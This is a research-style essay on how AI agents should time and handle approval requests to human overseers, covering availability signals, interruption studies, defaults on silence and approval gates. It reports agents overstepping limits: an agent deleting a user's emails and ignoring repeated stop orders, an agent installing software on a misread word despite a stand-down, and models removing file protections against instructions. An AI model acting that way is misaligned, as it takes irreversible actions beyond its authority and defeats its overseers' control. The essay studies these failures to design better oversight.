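The model's main limitation is how it treats availability. It assumes the person is equally likely to be free in every period, regardless of what happened in the one before, so it cannot represent a presentation that lasts until 11:30. It also assigns the same penalty to every notification, whether the person is on stage or idle at their desk. The controller must decide which questions to send before it observes whether the person is free. Nothing it observes helps it predict when they will next be free, and it can't ask them. It therefore has no reason to hold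 a question back for a better moment, and that choice is what people who would predict the overseer's availability and people who would negotiate it disagree about.

When the controller underestimated the person's availability, *a*, by 0.2, the pairwise policy's average cost was only 0.74% above the optimum, though in the worst batch it was about 10% above. This suggests that a rough estimate of how often the overseer is free is usually enough to decide between searching and asking. The result doesn't show how much an agent would gain from knowing when the overseer will be free, because availability in the model follows no pattern over time.

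Wang and colleagues recognise that people often check in for a while, answer several questions together and then leave. They suggest that agents have their questions ready when such a session begins. An agent could learn when the next session starts from a calendar or from the overseer's reply, so rationing works with either prediction or negotiation. If the overseer has ten minutes for requests at 11:30 and no other break before 14:00, the payment should be near the top of the list.

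## Whether signals about a person reveal their availability

An agent can ask its overseer when they will next have ten minutes for requests, or infer it from signals such as a calendar, a chat status or recent typing. Signals are enough only if they reveal an availability that does not depend on who is asking or why. The relevant studies are about colleagues contacting one another, so applying them to AI agents is again an inference.

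### Busy people answered more calls

*Understanding How the Projection of Availability State Impacts the Reception of Incoming Communication* (Teevan and Hehmeyer, 2013) analysed 103,962 workplace phone calls made on Lync, a Microsoft program that showed each user's status to colleagues. According to Microsoft's support page, Lync marked people as available when it detected that they were using their computers, and as busy when they had an appointment in their Outlook calendar. Users could also set their status by hand.

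*I Know You Know I'm Busy* (2013), a Slow Searching blog post about the study, reports that people answered 67% of calls when Lync showed them as busy and 44% when it showed them as available. This suggests that a "busy" status did not mean people were less open to interruption.

Teevan and Hehmeyer then surveyed 569 Lync users. Callers cared a lot about the other person's status and rarely called someone who looked busy unless the call was important. Recipients knew that callers could see their status, so they assumed that anyone who called when they looked busy had a good reason. The importance of a call was one of the main reasons people gave for answering.

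An invented example shows how this could produce the two rates.

| | Status: available | Status: busy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that are important | 40% | 95% |
| Chance of answering an important call | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of answering any other call | 20% | 10% |
| Share of all calls answered | 44% | 67% |

The person in this example is less willing to answer both kinds of call when busy, but answers a larger share of calls overall because the unimportant ones have stopped coming. So the Lync figures are compatible with "busy" describing something real, but they show that you can't measure it by the share of calls answered.

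Teevan and Hehmeyer say only that their explanation "may" be right, and scheduled phone calls could also explain part of the gap. People put these calls in their calendars, so Lync would have shown some recipients as busy just as a call they were expecting came in.

If the survey explanation is right, though, the status changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. It affected which calls people made, and recipients judged each call by the status the caller must have seen. FlowLight, a desk lamp that turned red when its owner was busy, also changed behaviour. About a quarter of the people Züger and colleagues interviewed had noticed that a green light could encourage interruptions, and one said colleagues came by just to say hello.

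This would mislead an agent that learns from records of past calls. It would conclude that the best time to reach people is when they are busy. If it then sent routine requests during meetings, overseers would stop assuming that a request during a meeting was important, and the pattern it had learned would disappear.

### Colleagues who could see that someone was talking

James Fogarty was one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers who found that talking was the best single clue that an office worker was busy. He and two IBM researchers then tested whether people would leave a colleague alone if they could see that the colleague was talking (Fogarty, Lai and Christensen, 2004, *Presence versus Availability*). They gave 26 people a program called MyVine for four weeks, which detected conversation through each person's laptop microphone and combined this with their location, computer activity and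 calendar. MyVine showed each colleague's photograph in full colour when it rated them as available and faded it to grey when it didn't. Moving the mouse over a photograph brought up icons for the individual signals, including a speech bubble for someone who was talking.

Participants looked at these details 2,560 times. They sent an instant message after 6.5% of lookups when the colleague was active on their computer and 2.5% when the computer was idle. They messaged active colleagues slightly more often when the speech bubble was showing, though that difference could easily be chance. They messaged active colleagues 40% less often when a calendar icon was showing, which could also be chance. Fogarty, Lai and Christensen conclude that people used the information mainly to see whether a colleague was there.

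The trial may have missed some of the people MyVine deterred. The speech-bubble result covers only participants who had already looked up a colleague's details, and participants looked up details less often when the colleague's photograph was fully grey. Some may have seen the grey photograph and given up. Most participants also used MyVine for less than a fifth of their communication, and probably turned to their usual tools when something was urgent.

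The speech bubble may have been accurate even if colleagues ignored it. *Connecting versus Calming* (Fogarty, 2004) suggests that people decided whether to make contact based on their own availability and wish to talk. The MyVine researchers add that senders face no consequences for a badly timed message, because complaining about one can seem ruder than sending it. Neither explanation would apply to an AI agent programmed to wait.

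A third explanation is that senders thought an instant message wouldn't bother someone who was talking, since the person could read it later. The researchers find this unsatisfying because it doesn't help to prevent interruptions, but that doesn't make it wrong. It would also help explain why FlowLight worked better, because FlowLight reduced visits in person, which are much harder to put off than messages. Some FlowLight users who saw a red lamp sent an email instead of walking over.

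### What a headset means

*Lost in translation* (Harr and Wiberg, 2008) describes an organisation that let colleagues see much more of one another than MyVine did. Many of its staff kept a camera running in their offices all day and followed a shared text chat. The researchers took part for about six months and interviewed ten of the users.

People nearly always glanced at a colleague's video before contacting them, but the video was often ambiguous. A headset could mean that someone was in an online meeting or listening to music. Colleagues told the two apart by the position of the microphone, mouth movements and what they knew of the person's habits. In one chat, a project leader who wanted help with a video tape learned that the colleague he needed was in a meeting, and asked whether the colleague might just have his headset on. Another project leader, Karl, was joking in the same chat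 and mentioned a few minutes later that he was in a board meeting.

Karl's colleagues knew that he usually answered during meetings. His calendar would have correctly shown that he was in a meeting, but an agent that treated meetings as unavailable time would have been wrong about him. This counts against a general rule about meetings, but not against prediction, since a model given a few months of Karl's replies could learn this habit.

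Harr and Wiberg found that people used these cues more often to decide how to approach a colleague than whether to. If the colleague looked busy, they sent a message that could be answered later. If they couldn't tell whether a headset meant the colleague was busy, they sent a private message asking whether it was a good time. The choice also depended on the errand and on how well the two people knew each other, as one would expect from the argument from situated availability. Pasumarthy, Dhara and Krishnaswamy, of Avaya Labs, likewise report that people with a "busy" status are willing to talk to some colleagues, and that people marked "available" are unwilling to talk to others.

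Harr and Wiberg conclude that machines should supply information and let a human interpret it and decide whether to interrupt. That works when a human is asking, but when an AI agent needs approval, the overseer may be the only human involved. In that case, either software interprets the information or the overseer must handle every request as it arrives.

### Labels that people choose for themselves

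People can also choose their own status instead of having it inferred from a headset. Wu, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied how people make this choice in *IM Receptivity and Presentation-type Preferences among Users of a Mobile App*. For two weeks, 43 people in Taiwan, nearly all students, used an app that estimated from their phone activity how open they were to messages. The app showed each participant's friends this estimate as the likelihood that the participant would read a message, respond to it or be "interruptible". Several times a day, the app asked participants what their real status was and what they wanted their friends to see.

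Participants changed something about the displayed status in 43.6% of their 4,392 reports. When the app rated their openness as medium or high, they lowered it about 30% of the time. They may just have been correcting the app's rating, which came from a simple formula, rather than hiding from their friends. They said they gave a false status in only 55 reports, usually to avoid being disturbed.

It is clearer that participants chose their words for the effect on other people. When they switched to the "interruptible" label, 64% of the time it was to show that they were extremely unavailable. Some wanted to convey that a message would annoy them. Another participant preferred "response probability 90%" to "I will respond" because the number left room not to reply. Wu and colleagues therefore call automatic status systems "social tools", and say their designers have to consider how users think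 their contacts will interpret a status.

Employers can also set etiquette around a status. The University of St Andrews' *Presence awareness in the workplace and why it matters* (2020) advises people not to message colleagues whose online status is busy unless the colleague writes first. Where people follow that advice, someone with plenty of time might set "busy" just to be left alone.

Such a status is meant for someone other than the agent. If the overseer blocked out 11:30 to 12:00 to go through requests from agents, their chat status would change to "busy" during the half-hour when they were available to the agents.

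### Using an estimate without letting it decide

People who favour sensing can accept much of this. In their main paper on the office sensors, Fogarty and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon proposed using their models to "negotiate interruptions" and said the models needn't take control away from anyone. A phone could tell a caller that the other person seemed busy and let the caller decide whether to go ahead or leave a message. An email program could deliver a less important message but delay its sound.

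They argued for sensors because people judge availability from cues anyone could see or hear. In Harr and Wiberg's study, the colleagues who interpreted the headsets did use such cues, but they also relied on months of working together and on what they wanted to ask, neither of which a microphone can pick up.

Whether signals can capture availability therefore depends on what "availability" means. Computer activity is reasonable evidence that someone is at their desk. The Carnegie Mellon models were fairly good at predicting when people would find interruptions in general highly unwelcome. Wu and colleagues cite work that used phone activity to predict whether people would attend to messages, with nearly 80% accuracy. Signals are an imperfect but useful guide to these facts about a person. But whether an overseer would welcome a particular request from an agent depends partly on the request,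 so signals about the overseer alone are not enough to determine it.

For the $40,000 payment, the agent could use the estimate to decide whether to send a silent message or make the overseer's phone ring. At 10:40, a silent message would be enough for a payment due at 14:00, but the agent would make the phone ring if the payment were due at 11:00. An error would do less harm than in a system that held requests back, because an overseer whom the agent wrongly judged to be busy could still see the message.

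If the agent consistently rang during presentations only when something was urgent, an overseer who knew this could also judge urgency from the timing of a request. They could take such a call seriously, as Lync users did with calls that came when they were busy. The overseer would lose that information if the agent made every request the same way.

### What an agent could observe

An office agent with the right permissions could read several signals without any new equipment.

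| Signal | What it could show at 10:40 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A presentation until 11:30 | Whether the presentation will overrun |
| Keyboard and mouse | Little activity | Whether the overseer is presenting, reading or out of the room |
| Chat status | "Busy" | Whether the overseer would make an exception for this payment |
| The agent's own past requests | How quickly the overseer usually replies during meetings | Whether those earlier requests were more urgent than this one |

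These signals overlap. If the chat program sets its status from the calendar and computer activity, as Lync did, the agent learns little more from reading all three, and their agreement shouldn't make it more confident.

Past response times are the most promising addition because they concern the same overseer and agent, but they can be biased in the same way as the Lync data. If the agent contacts the overseer during meetings only about urgent matters, its records will show quick replies during meetings. Designers could reduce this bias by recording each request's urgency and comparing only requests of similar urgency. They could also have the agent vary the timing of requests that can safely wait, to learn how the overseer responds to ordinary requests at different times.

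### The cost to the overseer's privacy

Better predictions usually require more information about the overseer. MyVine showed that a colleague had something in their calendar, but not what it was. With only that information, an agent couldn't tell a presentation from a half-hour set aside for approvals. It would have to read the calendar entries to tell them apart, and those might include private information such as medical appointments.

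Harr and Wiberg's participants didn't treat privacy as an important problem, even with cameras in their offices. The researchers point out that taking part was voluntary, that the core group knew one another well, and that the organisation had helped to develop the software. Staff could also switch a camera off or turn it to the wall. One man put a plant in front of his and gradually cut it back as he got used to being on screen. An overseer whose employer requires them to approve an agent's payments may have far less say over what the agent observes.

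About 14% of the FlowLight users surveyed felt exposed by the public display, and one worried that colleagues would see a yellow light and think they weren't working. An agent could avoid this by keeping its availability estimates private. Its approval log would still show when an overseer works and how long they take to answer. The company needs the log to record who approved each payment, but a manager could also use it to judge the overseer's performance.

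Body sensors reveal more about a person. The FlowLight team later tried a version that used heart rate, pupil size, blinking and brain activity, according to *Red light, green light invention prevents work interruptions* (2017). Maleck and Gross tested a system that tracked four people's eyes for three days to estimate their mental workload. Some felt watched at first or under pressure to keep looking at the screen, and one wouldn't have accepted the device at home. Their unease seems reasonable, since pupil size can also hint at emotions and whether someone is lying.

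Maleck and Gross recommend processing the raw measurements on the user's own machine, passing on only a broad category such as "high load", and giving users a switch that stops the monitoring at once. The four participants said local processing eased their worries, but such a small group can't show how a whole workforce would react. The researchers also recommend letting the calendar override the eye tracker, because someone can be mentally idle in a meeting and still be unavailable. That weakens the case for tracking the overseer's eyes, since the agent could read the calendar without an eye tracker.

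### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act already forbids some monitoring of this kind. Its ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work has applied since 2 February 2025, as Marassi (2025) explains in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but a system that chose convenient times for payment requests would probably not qualify for either.

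The ban covers only systems that use biometric data. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines define this data to include facial expressions, posture and typing style. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, but not detecting physical states such as fatigue or pain.

On that reading, an agent may use a calendar or its own record of response times, because neither is biometric. FlowLight is probably allowed too, because it counted keystrokes to measure activity, not to recognise emotion from the way someone types. A microphone that detects only whether anyone is talking is probably allowed for the same reason. Software that tried to detect irritation in the overseer's voice would be banned. Data-protection law still applies to systems outside the ban.

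Eye tracking is harder to classify. Mental workload resembles fatigue, which the guidelines exclude, but Maleck and Gross note that people themselves struggle to tell workload from stress. A system that labelled an overseer "stressed" would be much harder to defend than one that reported "high load", even if both used the same measurements.

The ban also restricts the most ambitious kind of prediction. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants used "interruptible" to express how annoyed a message would make them, so a predictor would need to estimate that annoyance too. An employer in the EU that used biometric sensors to do this would risk breaking the law, but it could still let the agent ask the overseer.

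## What an agent should do while no one answers

An agent can pick a good time to ask, or ask the person for one, and still get no reply. Early work on interruptions often left this case out. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) points out that Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut could act, do nothing or ask its user, but had no plan for an unanswered question. Work on AI agents still has this gap, and Turan lists the "infinitely-available" reviewer among the field's false assumptions.

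### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues had learned about unanswered requests from their own software, a system called Electric Elves. Ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used it heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. Each person had an agent, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Friday could reach its user through a box on their computer screen or through a handheld device.

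Friday most often had to decide whether the user would get to a meeting on time. It often lacked the information to tell, which the user usually had, but everyone else might be waiting in the meeting room while Friday waited for an answer.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples. When a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. Whenever it asked under these rules, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues turned up to meetings without having heard anything.

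The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user hadn't replied within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but when the agents began running around the clock, they made some dramatic mistakes:

- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit forced it to choose.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time-out.
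- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The research meeting and the unwanted presentation show the problem with a single, final hand-over. Friday could only leave the decision to its user or make it alone, and the time limit switched it from the first to the second. After five minutes of silence, it had to decide even though it had no more information about the user's wishes than before.

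The time limit doesn't explain the other two mistakes. Friday cancelled the director's meeting because it had generalised too far from its training examples and didn't consider how much harm a wrong cancellation would do. The agent that kept postponing was correctly following a rule it had learned, but it never looked ahead to see that one long postponement would annoy people less than 50 short ones.

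### Asking, buying time and asking again

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody decides. A step can give the decision to the user for a set time or return it to the agent. It can also change the arrangement with other people to allow more time, for example by postponing the meeting. With H for the human, A for the agent and D for a postponement, the old five-minute limit was H(5)A. Under the strategy HDHA, Friday would ask the user, postpone the meeting, ask again, and decide alone only if the user still hadn't replied.

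Friday chose the strategy with the highest expected utility. If a reply arrives at time *t*, its value is the quality of the decision, *Q*, minus the cost of having waited until then, *W*. Friday weights this by the probability *P* of a reply at that moment and adds up the results over time:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

It also subtracts the cost of any postponement, which in return delays the point at which waiting becomes expensive.

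Suppose a meeting starts in ten minutes and Friday doesn't know whether its user is coming. The user's decision is worth 100 units and Friday's is worth 60, because Friday is more likely to be wrong. Waiting loses nothing until the meeting is due to start, then loses 20 units a minute. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes reduces the value by 10 units. These values are invented, but the reply rates are based on average reply times from the Elves, which were five minutes for users at their desks and an hour for users on the handheld device. Each minute, the chance that the user replies is therefore 1 in 5 at the desk and 1 in 60 on the handheld.

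| Strategy | User at desk | User on handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 89.3 | −914.4 |
| Ask, then decide alone when the meeting is due to start | 95.7 | 66.2 |
| Ask, postpone once, then decide alone | 98.8 | 65.3 |

A user at their desk has an 11% chance of not replying before the meeting is due to start. If they haven't replied by then, Friday would wait another five minutes on average for an answer, losing 100 units to gain a decision worth only 40 more than its own. It should instead decide for itself or postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. Postponing is better because the user will almost certainly reply in that time. A user on the handheld has a 78% chance of not replying in the extra 15 minutes, so postponing would gain about 9 units and lose 10.

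The same comparison shows when a time limit makes sense. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent should eventually take a decision back if the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the person decide. If the chance of a reply and the loss from waiting stay the same from minute to minute, so does the result of the comparison, and an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit is useful only if the chance or the loss changes, for example when a meeting starts.

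Most of the benefit seems to come from not waiting forever. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers' model scored waiting indefinitely at −277, deciding alone at 14.8, and asking first and then deciding at 41.9. Adding a postponement raised the last score only to 42.05.

In the new version, Friday planned ahead and could postpone a meeting at most three times. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier mistakes, and that when they still made errors, it was typically by asking a few minutes too early. The evidence is limited because the researchers were among the users and had no comparison group. Users also adapted to the agents, with some coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

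### Why silence is not permission

Friday's users had given it authority over their meetings, so these strategies can end with the agent deciding. Whether someone will be on time is close to a clarification question, which an agent may answer for itself if it has to. The agent with the $40,000 payment has no such authority, so it may refuse or keep waiting, but it may not pay.

Without that restriction, the expected-utility calculation perversely gives an agent more freedom the harder its overseer is to reach. The slower Friday expected its user to be, the less often it asked, and when it expected a long enough delay, it made every decision alone. A purchasing agent that reasoned the same way could be more likely to pay without approval if it asked during the presentation than if it waited until 11:30.

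Treating silence as consent would also take away the freedom to leave a message unanswered, which office workers valued in instant messaging. If the agent made a payment whenever a request went unanswered, the overseer would have to check every message in case it was a request they wanted to refuse.

The Elves already let users forbid particular actions. Some users stopped Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations. The planning software put these rules ahead of expected utility and avoided any step that might lead to a forbidden action. An approval requirement can work the same way, with the agent calculating the best choice among the actions it is allowed to take. Mirsky and colleagues recommend transfer-of-control methods for today's agents, but say the models behind these methods must account for permissions and for whether actions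 are reversible.

### Choosing a default on silence

A company has at least five options for what its agent does when nobody answers. Most suit both approval requests and clarification questions under some conditions, but acting on a guess suits only clarification questions.

| Default on silence | Clarification question | Approval request |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the agent's best judgement | Suitable if a wrong guess does little harm | Unsuitable |
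| Refuse, leaving the action undone | Often wasteful | Suitable if the company can bear the delay |
| Do other work | Suitable | Suitable if the gate still blocks the action |
| Take a reversible partial step | Suitable | Suitable if the agent already has permission for that step |
| Pass the request to someone else | Suitable if they know the answer | Suitable only if they have authority to approve |

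If a company is happy for its agent to make small payments when the overseer is away, it should say so in a standing rule. The agent's authority then comes from the rule, which applies whether or not the overseer is away. But people may not settle much in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants without a software background set rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An "ask" rule doesn't cover what the agent should do if no one answers, so each one also needs a default.

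When no one answers, the usual safe choice is to refuse the action. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, has an optional approval gate. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, if a command needs approval and the software can't reach anyone to ask, the gate blocks the command by default, although users can loosen this setting. OpenClaw also treats a request that times out as denied.

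For the supplier payment, keeping the request open would be better than refusing it at a set time, because an overseer who picked up their phone at 13:50 could still approve it. But the facts may change during a long wait. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, therefore checks an action again after a person approves it and before it runs. If the supplier's account number had changed since 10:40, such a check could stop the payment.

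While it waits for an answer, the agent can work on other tasks or plan an alternative. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) allows this because a request for approval suspends only the action concerned. This requires a gate that reliably separates the blocked action from everything else. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested five widely used agent frameworks with approval gates and found that in all five, a parallel action could take effect while the agent was supposedly paused.

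While it waits, the agent could fill in the payment form and save it as a draft, so the payment can be made sooner if someone approves it. It could also ask the supplier for an extension. That moves no money, but it might make the supplier worry about the company's finances, and the agent can't undo that worry. The company should decide beforehand whether its agent may request extensions, and how many.

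A more permissive standard would let agents take the whole action if the user could still undo it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) counts an action as licensed if the agent discloses any unresolved doubt before the user loses the chance to object. An agent might cancel one restaurant booking and immediately mention that a second booking also matched the request. This is reasonable when the user is there to read the message. An overseer who is on stage until 11:30 can't object at 10:45, so their time to undo an action would have to start when they saw the message. Even then, the standard suits doubts about what the user meant better than actions that need a signature.

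The remaining option is to find another approver. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an "escalate" operation that sends the decision to a higher authority and suspends the agent until that authority responds. Friday could turn to anyone capable of making a decision, but someone who understands the invoice may have no right to approve it. The agent also shouldn't ask a second person after the first has refused, or it could keep asking until somebody agreed. The second person may not reply either, so the company still needs a final default.

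Holding the payment and escalating it can be cheap. Suppose that from 11:30 the overseer has the same 1 in 60 chance of replying each minute as the Elves users on their handhelds. The chance of no reply by 14:00 is then about 8%, so with a late fee of $200, the expected cost of waiting for approval is $16. If the agent also asks a second authorised person at 13:00, who replies at the same rate, the chance that neither answers in time falls to about 3% and the expected cost to $6. An overseer who boards a plane at noon won't reply at a steady rate, so the expected cost could be higher, up to the full $200.

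### The inbox that an agent deleted

None of these defaults helps much if the agent can forget that it is supposed to wait. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to, according to posts reproduced by Willison (2026). The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Yue wrote that her instruction was lost during compaction, and OpenClaw started deleting her emails.

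Between 18:00 and 18:03, Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice ordered it to stop. It kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

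Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed's (2026) *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. But a careful person would test an instruction on a small inbox first, and the test couldn't reveal a failure that occurred only in long conversations. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards promised it wouldn't happen again. That promise offered no more protection than the original instruction, because both were only text in a conversation.

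The explanation about compaction is Yue's own. Whatever the cause, no approval gate blocked the commands. It isn't clear from the posts whether she had switched on OpenClaw's gate. If a gate had covered deletion, its rule would have been stored in a settings file, which compaction doesn't touch, and the emails would have stayed where they were until she approved each command, even if she had been away all evening. Yan takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced.

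Models can also misjudge an instruction or reply that is still in their context. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been recommending a piece of software to the researcher in charge of it. The researcher wrote "continué", which they habitually used to mean "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once, although an oversight agent had told it to stand down. A gate that accepts only a specific answer to a specific request prevents a stray word from counting as approval.

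The gate also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three AI models by extending 100 real coding sessions. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a read-only file and could remove the protection itself. When the project's written instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did it. For a payment, the bank credentials can be kept in the gate, so that the agent can't pay without it.

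Even an approval gate outside the model needs testing. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports four publicly shared workflows for the automation tool n8n that carried out a protected action after the person clicked "reject". In the same audit, 7 of 300 approved actions remained unfinished. A company could test for both faults by approving one small payment, rejecting another, and checking its bank statement to see which went through.

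## Whether timing improves the decision the overseer makes

Suppose the agent holds its request until the presentation is over, and the overseer approves the $40,000 payment at 11:34. The overseer will probably be less annoyed than if the request had arrived in the middle of a slide. The company also needs to know whether the overseer is more likely to notice that the supplier's account number has changed, but researchers know much more about how timing affects annoyance than about how it affects the decision.

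### Interruptions at natural breakpoints

People perceive an activity as a series of units, and psychologists call the boundary between two units a breakpoint. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint in computer work. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one when moving to another file, and a coarse one when leaving the work for something unrelated, such as a media player. Someone who has just finished a unit has less to keep in mind, so an interruption should do less harm then.

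In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested this idea. They asked 25 people to mark the breakpoints in recordings of three computer tasks, then used the marks to predict the best and worst moments to interrupt. Next, 16 students each did 12 short tasks of correcting documents, summarising film clips or finding publications online. An experimenter watched the student's screen from another computer and, at a predicted best, predicted worst or random moment, filled it with the opening paragraph of a news story. The student then had to pick a headline for the story from three options. A quarter of the tasks had no interruption.

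The students rated each task afterwards.

| Rating | Worst moment compared with best | Random moment compared with best |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 56% higher | 43% higher |
| Time pressure | 55% higher | 37% higher |
| Frustration | 49% higher | 20% higher |

The last column matters most here because an agent that asks as soon as it needs approval interrupts the overseer at a more or less random moment. Only the difference in time pressure was statistically significant in that comparison, although an experiment with 16 students could easily have missed the other differences.

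Timing had no significant effect on how long the students spent on the main task or the headline question, or on how quickly they got back to work. The logs recorded only whole seconds, so small differences could have gone undetected. In later experiments, Iqbal and Bailey found that people resumed their work sooner when interruptions were delayed until a breakpoint, and that coarser breakpoints helped more. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) also found that people reacted faster and felt less frustrated when notifications arrived at breakpoints. The software used to detect breakpoints did so reasonably well but was worse than expected at telling coarser breakpoints from finer ones.

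Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during tasks with interruptions between them. In Iqbal and Bailey's summary of the results, people interrupted during a task took up to 27% longer to complete it, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as anxious.

None of these experiments measured the quality of an approval. The headline question came closest because it had a right answer, but Adamczyk and Bailey reported only how long the students took to answer it, not how often they were right.

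### Security messages during and after another task

Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, pointed out that earlier researchers had studied how interruptions affect the interrupted work but neglected how people respond to the interruption itself. They scanned people's brains while showing them permission warnings, sometimes while the people were holding something in memory. When a warning interrupted the memory task, activity fell in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in recalling facts. The size of the drop predicted how often people disregarded the warnings. When a warning came immediately after the memory task, activity was about the same as when people saw only the warning.

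An online experiment with a browser warning gave similar results. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* reports that 87% of people disregarded the warning when it appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They paid more attention when it appeared after a video or while a page was loading.

This is good evidence that timing affects whether people heed a message. But Jenkins and colleagues measured whether people did what the message recommended, and an approval request shouldn't recommend an answer. The overseer has to approve some requests and refuse others. If good timing only made people more cooperative, overseers would approve more bad payments as well as more good ones.

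Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017), in *Press accept to update now*, tested people on messages they should accept and messages they should decline. They gave 87 students strings of nine letters and numbers to memorise. In nine of the 36 rounds, a message interrupted the task and urged the student to accept a software update. Some messages looked genuine, some imitated a real company but contained errors, and some named no source. The students were more likely to accept the fraudulent messages when these interrupted the memory task than in a later questionnaire, which showed the same messages with no memory task and no time limit.

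An overseer who is presenting is also under mental strain, so this finding supports holding the request until 11:30. However, the students always answered the questionnaire second, after they had already seen the messages once and had possibly grown suspicious. They could also give the messages their full attention then, which an overseer at a breakpoint may not do. In an ordinary working day, the difference between a random moment and a well-chosen one is probably smaller than in this study.

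### Approvals from people with nothing else to do

Yan's August 2026 experiment shows how people handle an agent's requests when no other work competes for their attention. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of errands and travel. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. In the other seven, the assistant went beyond the tasks, for example by trying to buy a $25 lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet or read the participant's private messages.

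One group approved or denied each action. In a second group, an AI model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set one standing rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information.

| | Case-by-case approval | Model review first | Standing rules |
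|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

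The rules did little because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They set 114 "ask" rules but only 16 "never" rules and ten "allow" rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically.

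This group's much higher approval rate is hard to explain. They saw requests only where they had chosen "ask", so the people most opposed to an action may have already blocked it. That may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. If every overreaching action that didn't produce a request had been refused, the group's approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 40% for case-by-case approval. They also don't seem to have been hurrying, since they spent about nine seconds on each request, against about eight in the case-by-case group. Yan did not collect their reasons. Some of the group were recruited later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among those who had been randomly assigned.

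Some approvals of overreaching actions weren't mistakes. In the case-by-case group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to, but most travellers wouldn't mind. More worryingly, participants with standing rules approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions of a kind that, before the task, they had said the assistant should never do on its own initiative. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details or been careless.

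The participants had no other work competing for their attention, and the requests described each action in plain language and showed the amount, recipient or data involved. Yet even the most cautious group approved two in five of the overreaching actions. Participants may have been more relaxed because nothing real was at stake, but the result is a strong reason to doubt that asking at a quiet moment is enough to get a careful decision.

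### Why people approve things they should refuse

A poor approval could have at least four causes. If the overseer was busy, the agent should have waited. If the overseer had already handled too many requests, the agent should have asked less often. If the request was uninformative, the agent should have shown the overseer more. If the overseer lacked the expertise to judge the request, someone else should have decided.

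#### Too many requests

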